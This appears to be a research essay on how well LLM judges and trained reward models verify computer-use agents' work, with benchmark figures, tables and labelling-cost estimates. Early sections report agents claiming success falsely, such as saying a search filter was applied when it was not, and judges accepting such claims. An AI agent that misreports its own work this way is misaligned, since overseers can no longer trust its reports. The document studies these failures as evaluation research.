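Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges against human labels, using models such as GPT-4o (November 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024). They focused on precision, the share of attempts accepted by a judge that had succeeded. The best judge reached 69.8%, so if a developer trained an agent on the attempts it accepted, about three in ten training examples would be failures.

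The same judge has higher precision when the agent it evaluates succeeds more often. A judge that accepts 83% of successful attempts and 15% of failed ones has a precision of 70% if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and 89% if the agent succeeds 60% of the time.

In many of the errors, the judge credits the agent with something it didn't do. In one example, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge accepted the attempt and described a purchase that never took place. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it, and the judge repeated the claim. Such errors inflate success rates. For one agent on WebArena, experts counted 33.3% of attempts as successful, while the GPT-4o judge counted 52.6%.

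Newer judges make fewer errors, but of the same kind. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges in July 2026 on 1,019 human-labelled attempts at web, phone and desktop tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) was right 89.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) 89.5%. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error and made up two thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges.

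This seems to happen because judges rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw altered only 5–7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness. Judges therefore have trouble catching an agent that ends a failed attempt by announcing success.

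Running several judges doesn't solve this, because they tend to fail on the same attempts. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge. Sun and colleagues suggest that a prompt telling the judge to verify completion might help more, but they didn't test it.

### Training on 97,000 judge-labelled samples

Sun and colleagues also trained two reward models, called OS-Shepherd, on about 97,000 samples. Strong prompted judges supplied the labels, and the researchers kept an attempt only if nearly all the judges agreed. They first trained the models to imitate the judges' written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning focused on failures that looked like successes.

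These results show what training adds to a judge from February 2026, although the dataset was not small. The "hard" columns cover 284 attempts that are especially difficult to judge, 70% of which failed. The last two columns are estimates from Iyengar's formula for a verifier that accepts or rejects, using each model's acceptance rates and assuming an agent that succeeds half the time.

| Model | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, hard | Estimated best-of-5, all | Estimated best-of-5, hard |
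|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted | 76.7% | 39.4% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 83.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, prompted | 82.2% | 51.1% | 77.5% | 56.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 83.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 89.5% | 67.3% | 86.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 89.7% | 69.7% | 86.6% | 67.6% |

The estimates assume that a judge's errors are independent across attempts. In practice, a judge that accepts one unfinished attempt at a task may well accept the others, so real gains would be smaller. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact figures.

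Much of the 9-billion-parameter model's improvement came from judging more strictly. Before training, it accepted 98.9% of successes but caught only 59.9% of failures. After training, both rates were about 86%. On the hard set, accuracy rose by 21 points, but the average of the two rates rose by only 6 because the trained model also rejected many more successes.

The trained models match mid-priced commercial judges. OS-Shepherd-9B equals GPT-5 mini (August 2025) at 86.1% and beats Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), which scores 84.5%. It remains 3.6 points behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the full set and 9.5 points behind on the hard set. By contrast, a small trained model beat every frontier judge in Li and colleagues' 2025 test, so the advantage of training isn't permanent or general. The strongest judges in OSReward date from spring 2026, and later ones could change the comparison again.

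### A reward model trained on 860 trajectories

The smallest dataset in these comparisons produced the worst result. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B (early 2025) to judge desktop agents, using 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser, labelled by GPT-4o. They report that the model's precision on Lù and colleagues' benchmark rose by 7.5 points.

*CUARewardBench* tested the same model on ten categories of desktop software. With the same prompt, the trained model judged 54.8% of attempts correctly, compared with 59.6% for the untrained version and 80.1% for GLM-4.5V (August 2025), a much larger prompted model. Training again raised precision, from 63.1% to 70.0%. Accuracy fell while precision rose because the trained model had become very strict, accepting only 20% of the successful attempts, down from 50%.

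The benchmark paper attributes the result to the narrow training data, which is plausible but may not be the full explanation. Its figures imply that the trained and untrained models each judged 21 of the 30 Chrome attempts correctly, so even on the software used for training, the model made different kinds of errors but no fewer of them.

AgentRM's reward model worked in unfamiliar environments, although its 4,000 states also came from few environments. AgentRM and the desktop model differ in too many ways to say why. AgentRM's environments are text-based and mostly give partial credit, and its labels came from the environments' own rewards. The desktop model learned from screenshots and another model's verdicts.

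### How much data is a better judge worth?

In AgentRM, the reward model trained on 4,000 states scores 57.6, which is 5.5 points higher than the prompted LLM judge. If a better judge closed that gap and then improved further, a developer would need more states to keep up. The number of states would depend on how much the reward model's score rises each time the training data doubles. The rise is probably 0.6 points per doubling, but it would be 3.9 / log₂ 12, or about 1.1, if the reported score of 61.5 came from the set of 48,000 states.

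| Judge's gain over AgentRM's | Judge's score | States to match it, 0.6 per doubling | States to match it, 1.1 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 57.6 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 7.5 | 59.6 | 40,000 | 14,000 |
| 9.4 | 61.5 | 353,000 | 48,000 |
| 11.0 | 63.1 | 2.2 million | 133,000 |

The first 5.5-point gain took 4,000 states. Gaining another 5.5 points would take about five doublings at the steeper slope (33 times as much data) or about nine at the shallower one (550 times as much). Switching to a stronger judge, if one is available, could be far cheaper than collecting that data. But OSReward can't be used to predict how a 2026 judge would score on AgentRM's tasks, because it measures accuracy on finished desktop attempts, which doesn't convert into points on AgentRM's nine-environment average.

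The developer could also start training from the stronger model, which would raise accuracy at every dataset size. The table applies only to a reward model built on LLaMA-3-8B.

The trend of 0.6 points per doubling can't be extended to very small datasets. It implies that seven states would match the original judge and that a single state would score 50.4, and neither is believable. AgentRM's value head starts out untrained, so its first scores are essentially arbitrary, and a handful of examples can't fix that. A prompted judge avoids this problem because it answers in words. The true curve must begin near random choice and rise steeply somewhere before 4,000 states. Gao and colleagues' chat models and Shum and colleagues' coding models both did poorly with small training sets, which is consistent with such a curve. The reward model could match AgentRM's judge at 200 states or at 3,000,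 and only training runs at such sizes would show where.

### Choosing between labels and prompts

Labels are easiest to get where the environment supplies them, as in AgentRM, although the tree search still takes a lot of computation. Labelling the 1,019 attempts in OSReward by hand took about 800 hours, including repeated labelling and review, or about 47 minutes per attempt. At that rate, 4,000 attempts would take more than 3,000 hours. A developer with no automatic reward and a modest budget is probably better off labelling a few hundred attempts and using them to choose and test an LLM judge.

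For unfamiliar tasks, the breadth of the training data seems to matter more than whether the judge was trained. OS-Shepherd was trained on data from five platforms and agents from five model families, and it was the best open judge on two of three outside benchmarks. The model trained on 43 Chrome tasks did worse than it had without training. If the tasks will keep changing and the available labels cover only a narrow range of them, a prompted judge is the safer choice.

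How strong the judge must be depends on its use. One wrongly accepted attempt can spoil best-of-N selection, but reinforcement learning averages over many scores and may work with a weaker judge. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents on step rewards from two prompted judges, Qwen3-VL-4B (autumn 2025) and GPT-5 mini (August 2025). The smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, was more lenient, giving an average reward above 0.7 compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5 mini. The agent trained with Qwen3-VL-4B succeeded 36.6% of the time and the one trained with GPT-5 mini 36.8%, compared with 34.7% for rule-based rewards and 27.5% before training. The two results were probably so close because training subtracts the average reward of each group of actions, which removes any constant leniency. However, GPT-5 (August 2025) graded the final attempts, so judges' usual leniency may affect these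 success rates too.

A small trained model costs less overall than a prompted judge when many verdicts are needed. Sun, Cheng and colleagues describe a modest reinforcement-learning run that needs 51,200 verdicts. At May 2026 prices, these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Their training set began as 321,631 verdicts from prompted judges. If GPT-5.5 had supplied all of them at the same price per verdict as in the benchmark, the labels would have cost about $14,000, and the savings would cover that after six or seven runs. In general, when a judge supplies the labels and the trained model costs almost nothing to run, the savings cover the labelling cost once the model has produced about as many verdicts as the judge supplied. Prompting is cheaper when only a few thousand verdicts are needed.

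The two approaches also combine well. ToolRM, Web-Shepherd and OS-Shepherd are language models that write out an assessment, so each is a fine-tuned judge. They keep the base model's general knowledge, and training corrects particular faults, such as accepting unfinished work. Judges can also supply the training labels, although the trained model will then learn any error that all the judges share.

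Developers can use human labels for the attempts on which LLM judges disagree. *CUARewardBench* describes a panel that runs GLM-4.5V with two prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) with one, and gives a verdict only if all three runs agree. Its figures imply that the panel reached a verdict on 65% of attempts and was right on 92% of those, compared with 80% for the best single judge on all attempts. A developer could have people label the other 35% and fine-tune a judge on their answers. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because otherwise they would never see an unfinished task that every judge accepted.
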